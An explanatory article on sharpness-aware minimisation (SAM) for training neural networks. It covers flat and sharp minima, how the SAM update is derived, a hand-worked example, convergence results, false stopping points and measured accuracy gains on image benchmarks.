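# Sharpness-aware minimisation: how it works, what it gains and what theory explains

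## Training loss, test error and flat minima

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training moves a network's weights against the slope of the loss at their current values. SAM instead moves them against the slope at a nearby point where the loss is higher. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced the method at Google in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* and reported lower error on unseen images across several standard benchmarks. They built on an idea from the 1990s that a network whose loss stays low when its weights shift a little should do better on new data than one whose loss rises sharply.

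### What training minimises

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which people usually stack into one long vector w. An image classifier, for instance, takes in pixels and returns a score for each possible class. A loss function ℓ compares those scores with the correct label and returns a number, which is small when the network puts high confidence on the right answer. For classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. With n training examples xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the training loss is the average

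L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ).

The training loss matters only as a stand-in for the population loss, which is the expected value of ℓ on a fresh example from the same source as the training data. Nobody can compute the population loss exactly, so researchers estimate it by averaging the loss over a held-out test set. The generalisation gap is the population loss minus the training loss. Researchers usually estimate it as test loss minus training loss, as *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. Experimenters often count misclassified examples instead, so a classifier with 0% error on its training images and 14% on its test images has a gap of 14 percentage points. When two methods both reach 0% training error, the one with the smaller gap also has the lower test error. Otherwise, a method can have a smaller gap merely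 because it fits the training data worse, so test error is the safer measure for comparing methods.

Training starts from random weights and works downhill. The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of the loss's partial derivatives, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length gives the steepness. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, over and over. Since the full gradient requires a pass over every training example, most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which draws a small random batch B of examples at each step and uses their average gradient:

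w ← w − η · (1/|B|) Σ ∇ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ), summing over the examples i in B.

The number η is the learning rate. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives 32 to 512 examples as the typical batch size. One full pass through the training set is an epoch. Each step contains some noise because a batch is only a sample. Adam, a popular variant, also adapts the step size for each weight separately. With either method, practitioners add regularisers, which are meant to improve performance on new data. Two common ones are weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each step, and data augmentation, which supplies randomly cropped or flipped copies of the training images.

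### Many solutions fit the same data

Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an Inception network with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. That is about 33 weights per image. Without data augmentation or weight decay, the network classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained again. The network still fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give.

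The architecture, size, optimiser and settings were the same for the true labels and the random ones. In the classical argument, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reconstructs it, a network restricted to simple functions should have had high training error on the random labels. The training error was not high, so a limit on what the network can represent does not explain its good performance on the true labels.

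Even with the true labels, networks that fit the training set perfectly can differ widely in test accuracy. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained a ResNet-18, another standard image network, on the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images from two starting points. From ordinary random weights, plain SGD reached 100% training accuracy and 84.8% test accuracy. In the second run, they first made the network memorise randomly labelled, partly blanked-out copies of the images, then switched to the true labels. It again reached 100% training accuracy, but only 56.0% test accuracy.

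This way of training has to be chosen deliberately, and data augmentation together with weight decay nearly eliminated the difference (94.7% against 94.2%). Still, the experiment shows that the same network can fit the same training set perfectly in different ways, with very different test errors that can't be predicted from the training loss. Which of these fits a run reaches depends on the starting point, the algorithm and the regularisers.

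Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, showed that the weights with exactly zero loss usually form a continuous surface rather than isolated points. For a network with p weights, b outputs and n examples, the surface has p − bn dimensions. In the CIFAR-10 example that would be more than a million, but this is only a rough guide because the theorem assumes a squared loss and smooth activation functions. The theorem also allows the surface to be empty, which *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) rules out when the last hidden layer has more units than there are examples. With the cross-entropy loss, training approaches zero loss but never reaches it. The general picture still carries over well enough. Training can reach many different near-perfect fits, and an algorithm that tends to reach some of them rather than others could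 affect the test error without changing the training loss.

### Flat and sharp minima

One candidate for such a preference is to favour flat minima. A network with a single weight could have a training loss curve with two valleys that both touch zero, one wide with gentle sides and the other narrow with steep sides. Training could end at the bottom of either one. A small change in the weight would barely change the loss in the wide valley but would raise it steeply in the narrow one. The bottom of the wide valley is a flat minimum, and the bottom of the narrow valley is a sharp one.

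Keskar and colleagues draw a sketch of this kind to explain why the difference might matter for new data. The training set is only a sample, so the population loss is a slightly different curve. Suppose it is the same curve shifted a little to one side. The trained weight then sits slightly off the bottom of the population valley, which raises the population loss very little if the valley is wide but possibly a lot if it is narrow. This is only an intuition, because the two curves might equally well differ in height or shape.

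The cost of being slightly off is easy to calculate. Near its bottom a smooth valley looks like a parabola, L(w) = ½λ(w − w*)², where w* is the lowest point and λ is the curvature (the second derivative of the loss). At a distance ρ from w* the loss has risen by

½λρ².

With ρ = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.005 in a valley of curvature 1 and by 0.5 in a valley of curvature 100. A ten-class classifier that guesses uniformly has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3, so a rise of 0.5 is a serious drop in quality. The rise is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the distance.

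A real network has millions of weights, and its loss has a curvature in every direction. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes these curvatures. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small displacement ε raises the loss by about ½εᵀHε. Because H is symmetric, its eigenvectors can be chosen as perpendicular axes, and the curvatures along them are its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. A displacement with component aᵢ along the i-th axis raises the loss by about ½Σλᵢaᵢ², the sum of an independent parabola for each axis.

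Work on SAM often uses two summaries of the Hessian, its top eigenvalue and its trace. The top eigenvalue λ₁ is the curvature in the steepest direction. A displacement of length ρ raises the loss most when it lies along that direction, so the largest rise within distance ρ is ½λ₁ρ². The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. A random displacement of length ρ has an average squared component of ρ²/p along each of the p eigenvectors, so the average rise is ρ²/(2p) times the trace.

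These two numbers can rank the same pair of minima in opposite orders. Take a network with 1,000 weights, and again let ρ = 0.1. Minimum A has curvature 100 in one direction and zero in the other 999. Minimum B has curvature 1 in every direction. The worst displacement raises the loss by 0.5 at A and 0.005 at B, so A is 100 times sharper by that measure. A random displacement raises the loss on average by 0.0005 at A and 0.005 at B, so B is ten times sharper by that measure. A claim that a method "finds flatter minima" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) showed in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that, among the minimisers of the training loss and as ρ shrinks towards zero, penalising the worst-direction rise favours the smallest top eigenvalue, while penalising the average rise favours the smallest trace.

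Unless another measure is named, sharpness below means the worst-case quantity, the largest rise in training loss within distance ρ of the weights:

max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all ε of length at most ρ.

At a minimum of the loss, and for small ρ, this is the ½λ₁ρ² from above. Away from a minimum, the slope of the loss also adds roughly ρ times the length of the gradient.

### Flat minima before SAM

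The history of flat minima starts with Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's work on very small networks. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1995), they argued that many of the weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than at a sharp one, so the solution takes fewer bits to describe. By the minimum description length principle, which favours the model with the shortest description, the flat solution is simpler and should generalise better. Their algorithm looked for weights at the centre of the largest box within which the error stayed tolerable. It needed second derivatives, but the amount of computation was of the same order as for ordinary backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients.

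*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), the longer version of the work, includes a test on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where the best achievable error was 9.27%. Ten networks trained by flat minimum search finished 0.00 to 0.25 percentage points above that error, compared with 1.10 to 1.37 for ten trained in the ordinary way. The networks had 20 hidden units, and other experiments involved predicting the German stock index from as few as 24 training examples. The results were good, but they are limited evidence about networks with millions of weights.

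Interest revived in 2016 for a practical reason. Large batches are attractive because many processors can share the work of one step, but practitioners had noticed that they gave worse test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with Adam, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set, and repeated each run five times. They measured sharpness as the largest loss that a short search could find in a small box around the solution, expressed as a percentage increase. (To avoid dividing by nearly zero, they added 1 to the loss in the denominator.)

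| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
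| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Training accuracy was above 98% throughout. In every row the large-batch solution is sharper, usually by a factor of ten or more, and less accurate on the test set. A larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On MNIST sharpness rose more than 160-fold and accuracy fell by a fifth of a percentage point, while on CIFAR-100 the shallow network's sharpness rose about ninefold and accuracy fell by three points. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around the large-batch solutions rose steeply in only about 5% of directions, so these minima resembled A more than B in the example above. They argued that the noise in small batches shakes the weights out of narrow valleys, and that large batches have too little noise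 to do so.

Only batch size varied within each row, so sharpness may have caused the accuracy gap or merely accompanied it. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer et al., 2017) instead attributes the gap to too few weight updates, since a larger batch means fewer steps per epoch. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), the gap disappears entirely once the number of updates is adapted.

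Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 networks to try to go beyond single-cause comparisons. They varied seven training and architecture choices, with three values each, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second data set account for the rest. They stopped each run at the same training loss, about 0.01, so that differences in fit could not predict the generalisation gap. They then tested how well each of more than 40 measures ranked the networks by that gap. Their main score varies one choice at a time and averages the rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none and −1 means a reversed order.

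Counting the weights scored −0.154, so bigger networks tended to have smaller gaps. A worst-case sharpness measure scored 0.398, and a version that scales the perturbation to the size of each weight scored 0.516, slightly better than the 0.487 from ranking networks by their true gap with random noise of two percentage points added. The sharpness measures did best as a family. Jiang and colleagues cautioned that a training choice may lower both the sharpness and the gap without one causing the other, and they called their own controls for this only a small step. A follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), examined 24 of these measures and found that each always predicted the wrong direction in at least one setting. More recent critics, including Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), reject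 flatness as a universal stand-in for generalisation.

Foret and colleagues cited both the large-batch results and the study of 10,000 networks when they proposed reducing sharpness directly during training. Whether that works is a separate question from whether sharpness predicts test error across networks. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with weight decay. Penalising the size of the weights often helps, even though their size is not always a reliable guide to which of many trained networks generalises best. SAM could likewise be useful even if the theory behind it turned out to be wrong.

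How large SAM's gains are, and where they hold, is a separate question from whether any proved result explains them. In one of the original experiments, SAM cut the test error of a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 16.5%, using two gradient computations per step. Image benchmarks of that size are only a small part of what people train networks on. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, judged the existing justifications for SAM's success incomplete. In November 2026, Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, wrote that the rigorous understanding of SAM was still limited for networks that fit their training data perfectly. The new bound they proved covers only sufficiently wide networks with a single hidden layer.

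## The SAM update, step by step

Foret and colleagues wanted weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss, so they put a maximum inside the usual minimisation:

minimise over w: [ max L(w + ε), over all ε of length at most ρ ].

The inner maximum is the training loss plus the sharpness. Foret and colleagues also kept the usual weight-decay penalty. Finding the inner maximum exactly would mean searching a ball in millions of dimensions at every training step, so they used two approximations, which reduce the method to a few lines of code.

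### From the min-max problem to a formula

The first approximation treats the loss near w as a sloping plane:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + εᵀ∇L(w).

Only the second term depends on ε. The product of two vectors of given lengths is largest when they point the same way, so the best ε of length at most ρ is

ε = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖.

This is the ascent step. It runs straight uphill and always has length ρ, however steep or shallow the slope is. (Foret and colleagues derived it for other ways of measuring the length of ε too. Ordinary Euclidean length gave better accuracy on CIFAR-10 than a limit on the largest single component.)

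The quantity to minimise is now L(w + ε(w)). The weights enter it twice, once directly and once through ε, because the uphill direction changes as the weights move. The chain rule gives

∇[L(w + ε(w))] = ∇L(w + ε) + (∂ε/∂w)ᵀ ∇L(w + ε).

Since ε comes from the gradient, its derivative contains the Hessian. With u for the unit vector ∇L/‖∇L‖ and I for the identity matrix,

∂ε/∂w = (ρ/‖∇L‖) (I − uuᵀ) H.

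A computer can evaluate the Hessian term without ever storing H, but it adds to the cost. The second approximation is to drop it. That leaves the gradient at the perturbed point, and the descent step is

w ← w − η ∇L(w + ε).

The step starts from w. The perturbed point supplies only the gradient, and the algorithm then discards it.

### The algorithm, its cost and m-SAM

In practice the algorithm estimates both gradients from the same batch of examples. With L_B for the average loss on batch B, the whole method is:

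```
input: starting weights w, learning rate η, radius ρ
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch B of training examples
    g = ∇L_B(w)                  # gradient at the current weights
    ε = ρ · g / (‖g‖ + 10⁻¹²)    # ascent step
    h = ∇L_B(w + ε)              # gradient at the perturbed weights
    w = w − η · h                # descent step, taken from w
```

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. To combine SAM with momentum or Adam, a practitioner passes h to the optimiser instead of the ordinary gradient.

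Each SAM step computes two gradients, so an epoch takes roughly twice as much computation as an epoch of SGD. To allow for this in their CIFAR comparisons, Foret and colleagues also ran the SGD baselines for twice as many epochs and reported whichever length did better.

The radius ρ is the only new setting. Foret and colleagues compared six values from 0.01 to 0.5 on a held-out tenth of the training data. The best value was 0.01 on a data set of house numbers, 0.02 or 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.05 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. They recommend 0.05 as a default and used it for all the networks they trained from scratch on ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs. In a network with a million weights, a step of length 0.05 changes a typical weight by only about 0.00005.

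A perturbation of fixed length ρ disturbs a network with small weights more than one with large weights, and a variant called adaptive SAM corrects for this. Other methods set ρ during training. *Curvature-Scaled Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) lists several, including one that learns ρ from validation data and one that fixes the allowed rise in loss instead of the perturbation's length.

Parallel hardware changes the method, because the simplest way to share a batch among several chips gives each chip its own ε. Each chip computes a gradient on its share of the batch, takes its own ascent step and computes a second gradient. The chips communicate only once, to average the second gradients. Foret and colleagues did this. Their CIFAR runs split batches of 256 images over eight GPUs, so each GPU computed its ε from 32 images. Their ImageNet runs put 128 images on each of 32 cores.

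This procedure no longer approximates the objective at the top of this section. That objective has a single worst-case ε for the whole training set (n-SAM). The parallel version takes a separate worst case for each group of m examples and averages the results (m-SAM):

n-SAM: max over ε of the average loss on all n examples.
m-SAM: the average, over groups of m examples, of each group's own max over ε.

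Each group gets its own perturbation, chosen to raise that group's loss the most, so the m-SAM objective is never lower than the n-SAM one. Even on a single chip, SAM with batches of 128 is 128-SAM, because the ascent step uses only the current batch. Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups tended to give lower test error, so they advised against synchronising the perturbations across chips.

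### One step by hand

Two weights are enough to see how different a SAM step can be from an ordinary one. Take the loss

L(w) = ½(10w₁² + w₂²),

a valley with curvature 10 across it and curvature 1 along it. The weights start close to the bottom, at (0.01, 0.01), with ρ = 0.05 and η = 0.1.

The gradient is (10w₁, w₂) = (0.1, 0.01), which has length 0.1005. Dividing by that length and multiplying by 0.05 gives the ascent step ε = (0.0498, 0.0050). The perturbed point is (0.0598, 0.0150), and the gradient there is (0.598, 0.015). Its first component is about six times as large as before because the ascent step moved the weights mostly along the steep direction. SAM multiplies this gradient by 0.1 and subtracts the result from the original weights.

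| Point | w₁ | w₂ | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.00055 |
| Perturbed point | 0.0598 | 0.0150 | 0.01796 |
| After one step of gradient descent | 0 | 0.0090 | 0.00004 |
| After one step of SAM | −0.0498 | 0.0085 | 0.01241 |

Gradient descent lands exactly on the valley floor. SAM overshoots it and ends on the opposite wall at w₁ = −0.050, where the training loss is about 23 times higher than at the start. Both make nearly the same progress along the valley.

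The next SAM step takes w₁ back to +0.050, and the one after that to −0.050 again. The bouncing never stops, while w₂ shrinks by about 11% per step. In a valley of curvature λ, with a learning rate small enough for gradient descent to converge, the weight ends up alternating between +a and −a, where

a = ηλρ / (2 − ηλ).

This follows from solving −a = a − ηλ(a + ρ) for a. With the settings above, a is 0.05 when the curvature is 10 and 0.0026 when it is 1. The loss at those turning points is 0.0125 in the steep valley and less than 0.000004 in the gentle one. So SAM with a fixed learning rate can stay very close to the bottom of a gentle valley but not of a steep one. Reducing the learning rate shrinks the bounce, which is one reason schedules that lower η towards the end of training matter here.

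### A penalty on the steepness of the loss

Another way to understand the update is to ask what ordinary loss function it roughly minimises. Expanding the loss at the ascent point in powers of ρ gives

L(w + ρu) = L(w) + ρ uᵀ∇L(w) + O(ρ²) = L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖ + O(ρ²),

since the product of u with the gradient is the gradient's length. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) calls the version without the O(ρ²) part Penalty SAM. For small ρ, then, SAM approximately minimises the training loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient.

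To first order in ρ, SAM's update uses the gradient of the penalised loss. The gradient of ‖∇L‖ is Hu, so the penalised loss has gradient ∇L + ρHu. SAM takes its gradient at w + ρu, where ∇L(w + ρu) ≈ ∇L + ρHu. It therefore gets the effect of the Hessian term from two ordinary gradients.

The same trick works for a penalty of any strength. To minimise L + λ‖∇L‖, *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) uses the mixture

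(1 − α) ∇L(w) + α ∇L(w + ρu), with α = λ/ρ.

SAM is the case α = 1, where ρ alone sets both how far away the second gradient is computed and how strong the penalty is. The mixture lets the two be set separately.

The expansion also shows how large the dropped Hessian term is. To lowest order, the projection I − uuᵀ removes everything in it that is parallel to the gradient. What remains is

(ρ²/‖∇L‖) H (I − uuᵀ) H u.

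This term is of second order in ρ, which justifies dropping it early in training. But it is divided by the length of the gradient, so its relative importance grows as training converges. When Foret and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without the term, the two update directions were almost identical during the first half of training and drifted apart near convergence. The network trained without the term had the lower test error, which they could not explain.

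In the two-weight example, the dropped term is (0.022, −0.022), and the gradient that SAM keeps is (0.598, 0.015). Adding the term would reverse the sign of the second component, so w₂ would rise from 0.0100 to 0.0107 instead of falling to 0.0085. A larger w₂ turns the gradient slightly towards the gentle axis, so the ascent step points less directly at the steep wall and reaches a lower loss. This suggests that minimising the loss at the ascent point exactly would have the unwanted effect of favouring weights from which the ascent step is worse at finding high loss.

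Wen and colleagues have a similar general result. They showed that using either of the two approximations alone leads to a wrong conclusion about which minima SAM prefers, but using both happens to give the right one for full-batch gradients.

The gradient-norm approximation holds only when ρ times the curvature is small compared with the length of the gradient, so it fails near a minimum. In the worked step, the ascent raises the loss by 0.0174, of which the term ρ‖∇L‖ accounts for 0.0050 and the curvature for 0.0124. Exactly at a minimum the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero whether the minimum is flat or sharp. Only the curvature term ½λ₁ρ² remains of the worst-case rise, so any preference among minima has to come from effects of that order.

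### Whether the update solves the stated problem

The SAM update minimises the stated objective only if the ascent step comes close to the worst point in the neighbourhood. In the worked example, the loss rises by at most 0.0175 within the ball of radius 0.05, and the ascent step achieves 99.5% of that rise.

In real networks, how close one ascent step comes to finding the maximum loss depends on the network and on m. Foret and colleagues tried several smaller steps in place of one while training on CIFAR-10. Near convergence, five steps found a maximum loss only about 3% higher on each batch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared one step with 100 steps on finished networks, at ρ = 0.1. For a network trained by ordinary SGD on CIFAR-10, with groups of 1,024 examples, the 100-step search found a sharpness up to ten times larger. The gap tended to be smaller for smaller groups. In several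 experiments, including those in *1st-Order Magic* (Tiwary and Aananth, 2024), extra ascent steps left test accuracy almost unchanged.

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, raise a more basic objection. Even if the ascent step found the exact maximum, SAM would apply the gradient from that point at the current weights, which isn't guaranteed to lower the maximum over the neighbourhood. In the extreme case, a gradient from a very distant point carries almost no information about the loss around the current weights. The standard justification neglects the derivative of ε, but this doesn't explain why the gradient from the perturbed point should work better than the local one.

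Their own explanation is that the weights should move directly away from a nearby peak in the loss. Chen and Zhou plotted the loss around the weights of a ResNet-18 during SAM training, on the plane through the local gradient and the gradient from the ascent point, and found that the latter usually pointed closer to the peak. The same is true in the two-weight example. The direction from the starting weights to the true worst point lies 1.0° from the w₁ axis, compared with 1.4° for the gradient from the ascent point and 5.7° for the local gradient.

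Chen and Zhou also proved a version of this claim. If the loss is well approximated by a quadratic with positive curvature in every direction, and the two gradients are not parallel, then beyond some distance from the weights the loss is higher along the ascent point's gradient than along the local gradient. It is higher still along some weighted combination of the two. These assumptions are strong, since an overparameterised network usually has many directions with no curvature, and the proof doesn't show that the distance is as short as the radii people use. Because of these limitations, Chen and Zhou also checked the comparison in actual training runs.

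Their method, XSAM (for "explicit" SAM), searches for the peak directly:

1. Take the usual ascent step and compute the gradient there.
2. Consider the plane through two directions, the one from the weights to the ascent point and the one along the new gradient.
3. Rotate from the first direction towards the second and beyond it, trying 20 to 40 angles, and measure the loss at a fixed distance ρₘ along each.
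4. Move the weights directly away from the direction with the highest loss, with the same step length that SAM would use.

Testing each angle takes a forward pass, and searching at every step would add a lot of computation. Because the best angle changes slowly, XSAM repeats the search only once per epoch. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs took 2.43 hours with XSAM and 2.40 with SAM.

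| Network and task | SGD | SAM | XSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 96.15% | 96.59% | 96.74% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.55% | 80.93% | 81.24% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 57.02% | 62.81% | 63.82% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | – | 77.04% | 77.22% |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | – | 67.80% | 68.32% |
| Transformer, translation (BLEU score) | – | 35.30 | 35.63 |

XSAM beat SAM in every comparison that Chen and Zhou report in this setting, including six more with other image networks. The margins are small compared with SAM's lead over SGD. On the three ResNet-18 rows, XSAM improves on SAM by 0.15 to 1.0 percentage points, while SAM improves on SGD by 0.4 to 5.8. XSAM also has an extra setting to tune, the distance ρₘ. The results fit the explanation that pointing more accurately at the peak helps, but SAM's cruder update already achieves most of the gain over SGD.

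### Convergence with a fixed radius

The standard guarantee for ordinary gradient descent on a smooth loss is that, over a long run, the gradient shrinks towards zero, so the weights approach a stationary point. SAM with a fixed learning rate fails to do this in the simple valley example above.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved a guarantee for SAM with batch gradients. They assumed that the gradient of each example's loss changes at a rate of at most β (β-smoothness) and that single-example gradients have a variance of at most σ² around the full gradient. With T steps, batches of b examples, a starting loss L(w₀) and a lowest possible loss L*, the average squared length of the gradient over the run is, in expectation, at most

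(4β/√T) (L(w₀) − L*) + 8σ²/(b√T).

This falls towards zero as T grows, at the same rate as for SGD. However, the result covers a modified algorithm whose ascent step is ρ_t∇L, without the division by ‖∇L‖, so the step gets shorter as the gradient shrinks. The multiplier must also be ρ_t = 1/(βT^¼), which halves when the run is 16 times longer. A second part of the theorem, for an easier class of losses, has ρ_t decrease during the run.

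Practitioners normalise the gradient and keep ρ constant. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed only the normalisation and retuned the multiplier, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 4.15% test error, compared with 3.94% for standard SAM and 4.75% for ordinary training. SAM can therefore improve on ordinary training without normalisation, but a guarantee proved for one version may not hold for the other.

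*Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (Si and Yun, 2023) analyses the version of SAM that people use. It illustrates the effect of normalisation with the loss (xy − 1)², whose minima form a curve. Without normalisation, SAM stops at a nearby minimum, much as gradient descent does, whereas with normalisation it moves along the curve to the flattest minimum, at (1, 1).

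Their results for constant ρ depend on the shape of the loss and on whether the gradients come from the whole training set or from batches. In the table, a convex loss is one that never curves downwards, and a strongly convex loss is one that curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere.

| Loss | Full-batch gradients | Batch gradients, same batch for both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Reaches the minimum, with an error of order 1/T² | Can stay above the minimum by an amount of order ρ² |
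| Convex | Gradient shrinks to zero | Gradient can stop shrinking at a length of order ρ, and the loss can stay arbitrarily far above the minimum |
| Non-convex | Gradient can stop shrinking at a length of order ρ | The same |

For the non-convex case with full-batch gradients and learning rate 1/β, they proved that the average squared length of the gradient is at most a term that vanishes as T grows, plus β²ρ². The worked example, with β = 10 and η = 0.1, meets this limit exactly. Its gradient settles at a length of 0.5, which is βρ. Since that loss is strongly convex, a smaller learning rate would cure the problem there, and Si and Yun's 1/T² guarantee in fact uses a learning rate that falls as the run gets longer. (Gradient descent does better on such losses, with an error that shrinks exponentially.)

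Si and Yun's non-convex example is a sine wave with a wavelength of 1.2ρ, so an ascent step of length ρ covers five-sixths of a wave. From a point one-sixth of a wave uphill from a trough, the step passes over the crest and ends at the bottom of the next trough. The gradient there is zero, so the descent step is also zero and SAM stops on the slope. Si and Yun proved that SAM ends up stuck at such a point from almost every starting point, for any learning rate up to 1/β.

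The mechanism is different in the batch examples, where the average loss is convex but the loss on some individual data points curves downwards in places. An ascent step that uses only one such point can trap the weights in an interval away from the minimum.

*Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (August 2026) extends Si and Yun's obstruction to a wider family of ascent rules. To try to remove the floor, it proposes a rule that keeps the usual perturbation while the gradient is large and makes the perturbation proportional to the gradient near a stationary point.

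It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the aim of training is not to reach the exact minimum of the training loss. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, the final training loss was 0.0034 with SAM and 0.0013 without it. Both networks classified every training image correctly, and the SAM network had the lower test error, so a small residual loss of this kind looks harmless.

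### False stopping points

SAM can stop on a slope because its ascent step lands in a valley, and this can happen much more widely than in the specially constructed sine wave. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Can Hallucinate Minimizers* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) calls such places hallucinated minimisers. At a hallucinated minimiser, the gradient is nonzero at the current weights but zero at the perturbed point, and the loss at the perturbed point is as low as it can locally be. SAM stays put although plain gradient descent would still make progress.

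Park and colleagues proved that such points exist whenever a smooth loss has a minimum and an isolated peak. Near the peak, the gradient points towards it from all sides, so at some spot on the side of the peak away from the minimum, the gradient points straight at the minimum. If ρ equals the distance from that spot to the minimum, the ascent step lands on the minimum. Varying the spot gives a whole interval of radii for which this works, including values at least as large as the distance between the peak and the minimum. A convex loss has no such points, because a step along the gradient always raises the loss and so cannot end at a minimum.

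Park and colleagues also proved that, under further conditions, SAM with a small enough learning rate converges to a group of these points if it starts nearby. They then found a case of SAM reaching such a point in a two-layer network trained on MNIST digits with full-batch gradients and ρ = 1.8. After a long run, the gradient had a length of 0.063 at the weights and 5 × 10⁻⁹ at the perturbed point. When they moved the weights by 0.1 in a random direction and ran 1,000 more steps, the weights returned to the same region.

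With 80 random starts per radius, every run at ρ = 1.0 reached a training loss near zero. At larger radii, up to 1.9, a substantial fraction of runs got stuck at a positive loss and lost much of their test accuracy, while other runs at the same radius did fine.

The warning signs also appeared in a ResNet-18 trained with full-batch SAM. On CIFAR-100 with ρ = 2.0, the final loss was 0.828 at the weights and 0.014 at the perturbed point, so the step meant to increase the loss reduced it. With ρ = 0.5, the losses were 0.050 and 0.009. The theorems do not cover this network because its activation function has sharp corners. Park and colleagues treat these measurements as consistent with hallucinated minimisers, but not as proof of them.

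All of these radii are at least ten times the default of 0.05. With ordinary batches on CIFAR-100, SAM's accuracy peaked at ρ = 0.3, and training became less stable as ρ grew further. Park and colleagues suggest running plain SGD for the first 10% of training, then switching to SAM, because a network is more likely to be near a peak while its loss is still high. With this schedule, no MNIST runs got stuck at any radius they tried. On CIFAR-100, it raised the best accuracy from 77.05% to 77.49% and made the result less sensitive to ρ. They have no theorem for batch gradients.

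## Measured gains across architectures and tasks

SAM doubles the computation per step, so it is worth using only if it lowers test error more than using the extra computation in some other way would. Published gains range from zero to more than ten percentage points. They depend on the kind of network, how much data and regularisation the baseline already has, and whether the baseline gets the same amount of computation.

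### The original image benchmarks

Foret and colleagues provided the first evidence for SAM's gains. They tested five training set-ups with three levels of data augmentation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, running each combination five times with SAM and five times without. SAM had the lower test error in all 30 comparisons.

The size of the gain varied a lot. PyramidNet, a residual network whose layers widen gradually with depth, is a good example because it was tested with and without two strong regularisers, ShakeDrop and AutoAugment. ShakeDrop randomly disturbs the network's layers during training, and AutoAugment applies image distortions chosen by an automated search. The figures are test errors on CIFAR-100.

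| Network and regularisers | Ordinary training | SAM | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet, basic augmentation | 19.7% | 14.6% | 5.1 |
| PyramidNet, AutoAugment | 14.6% | 11.6% | 3.0 |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, basic augmentation | 14.5% | 13.3% | 1.2 |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop and AutoAugment | 10.6% | 10.3% | 0.3 |

SAM removes about a quarter of the plain network's errors, but only about 3% when the network already uses both AutoAugment and ShakeDrop. On the plain network, SAM alone does about as well as either regulariser alone, so their effects seem to overlap. The 10.3% error rate with all three was still a record at the time for CIFAR-100 without extra training data.

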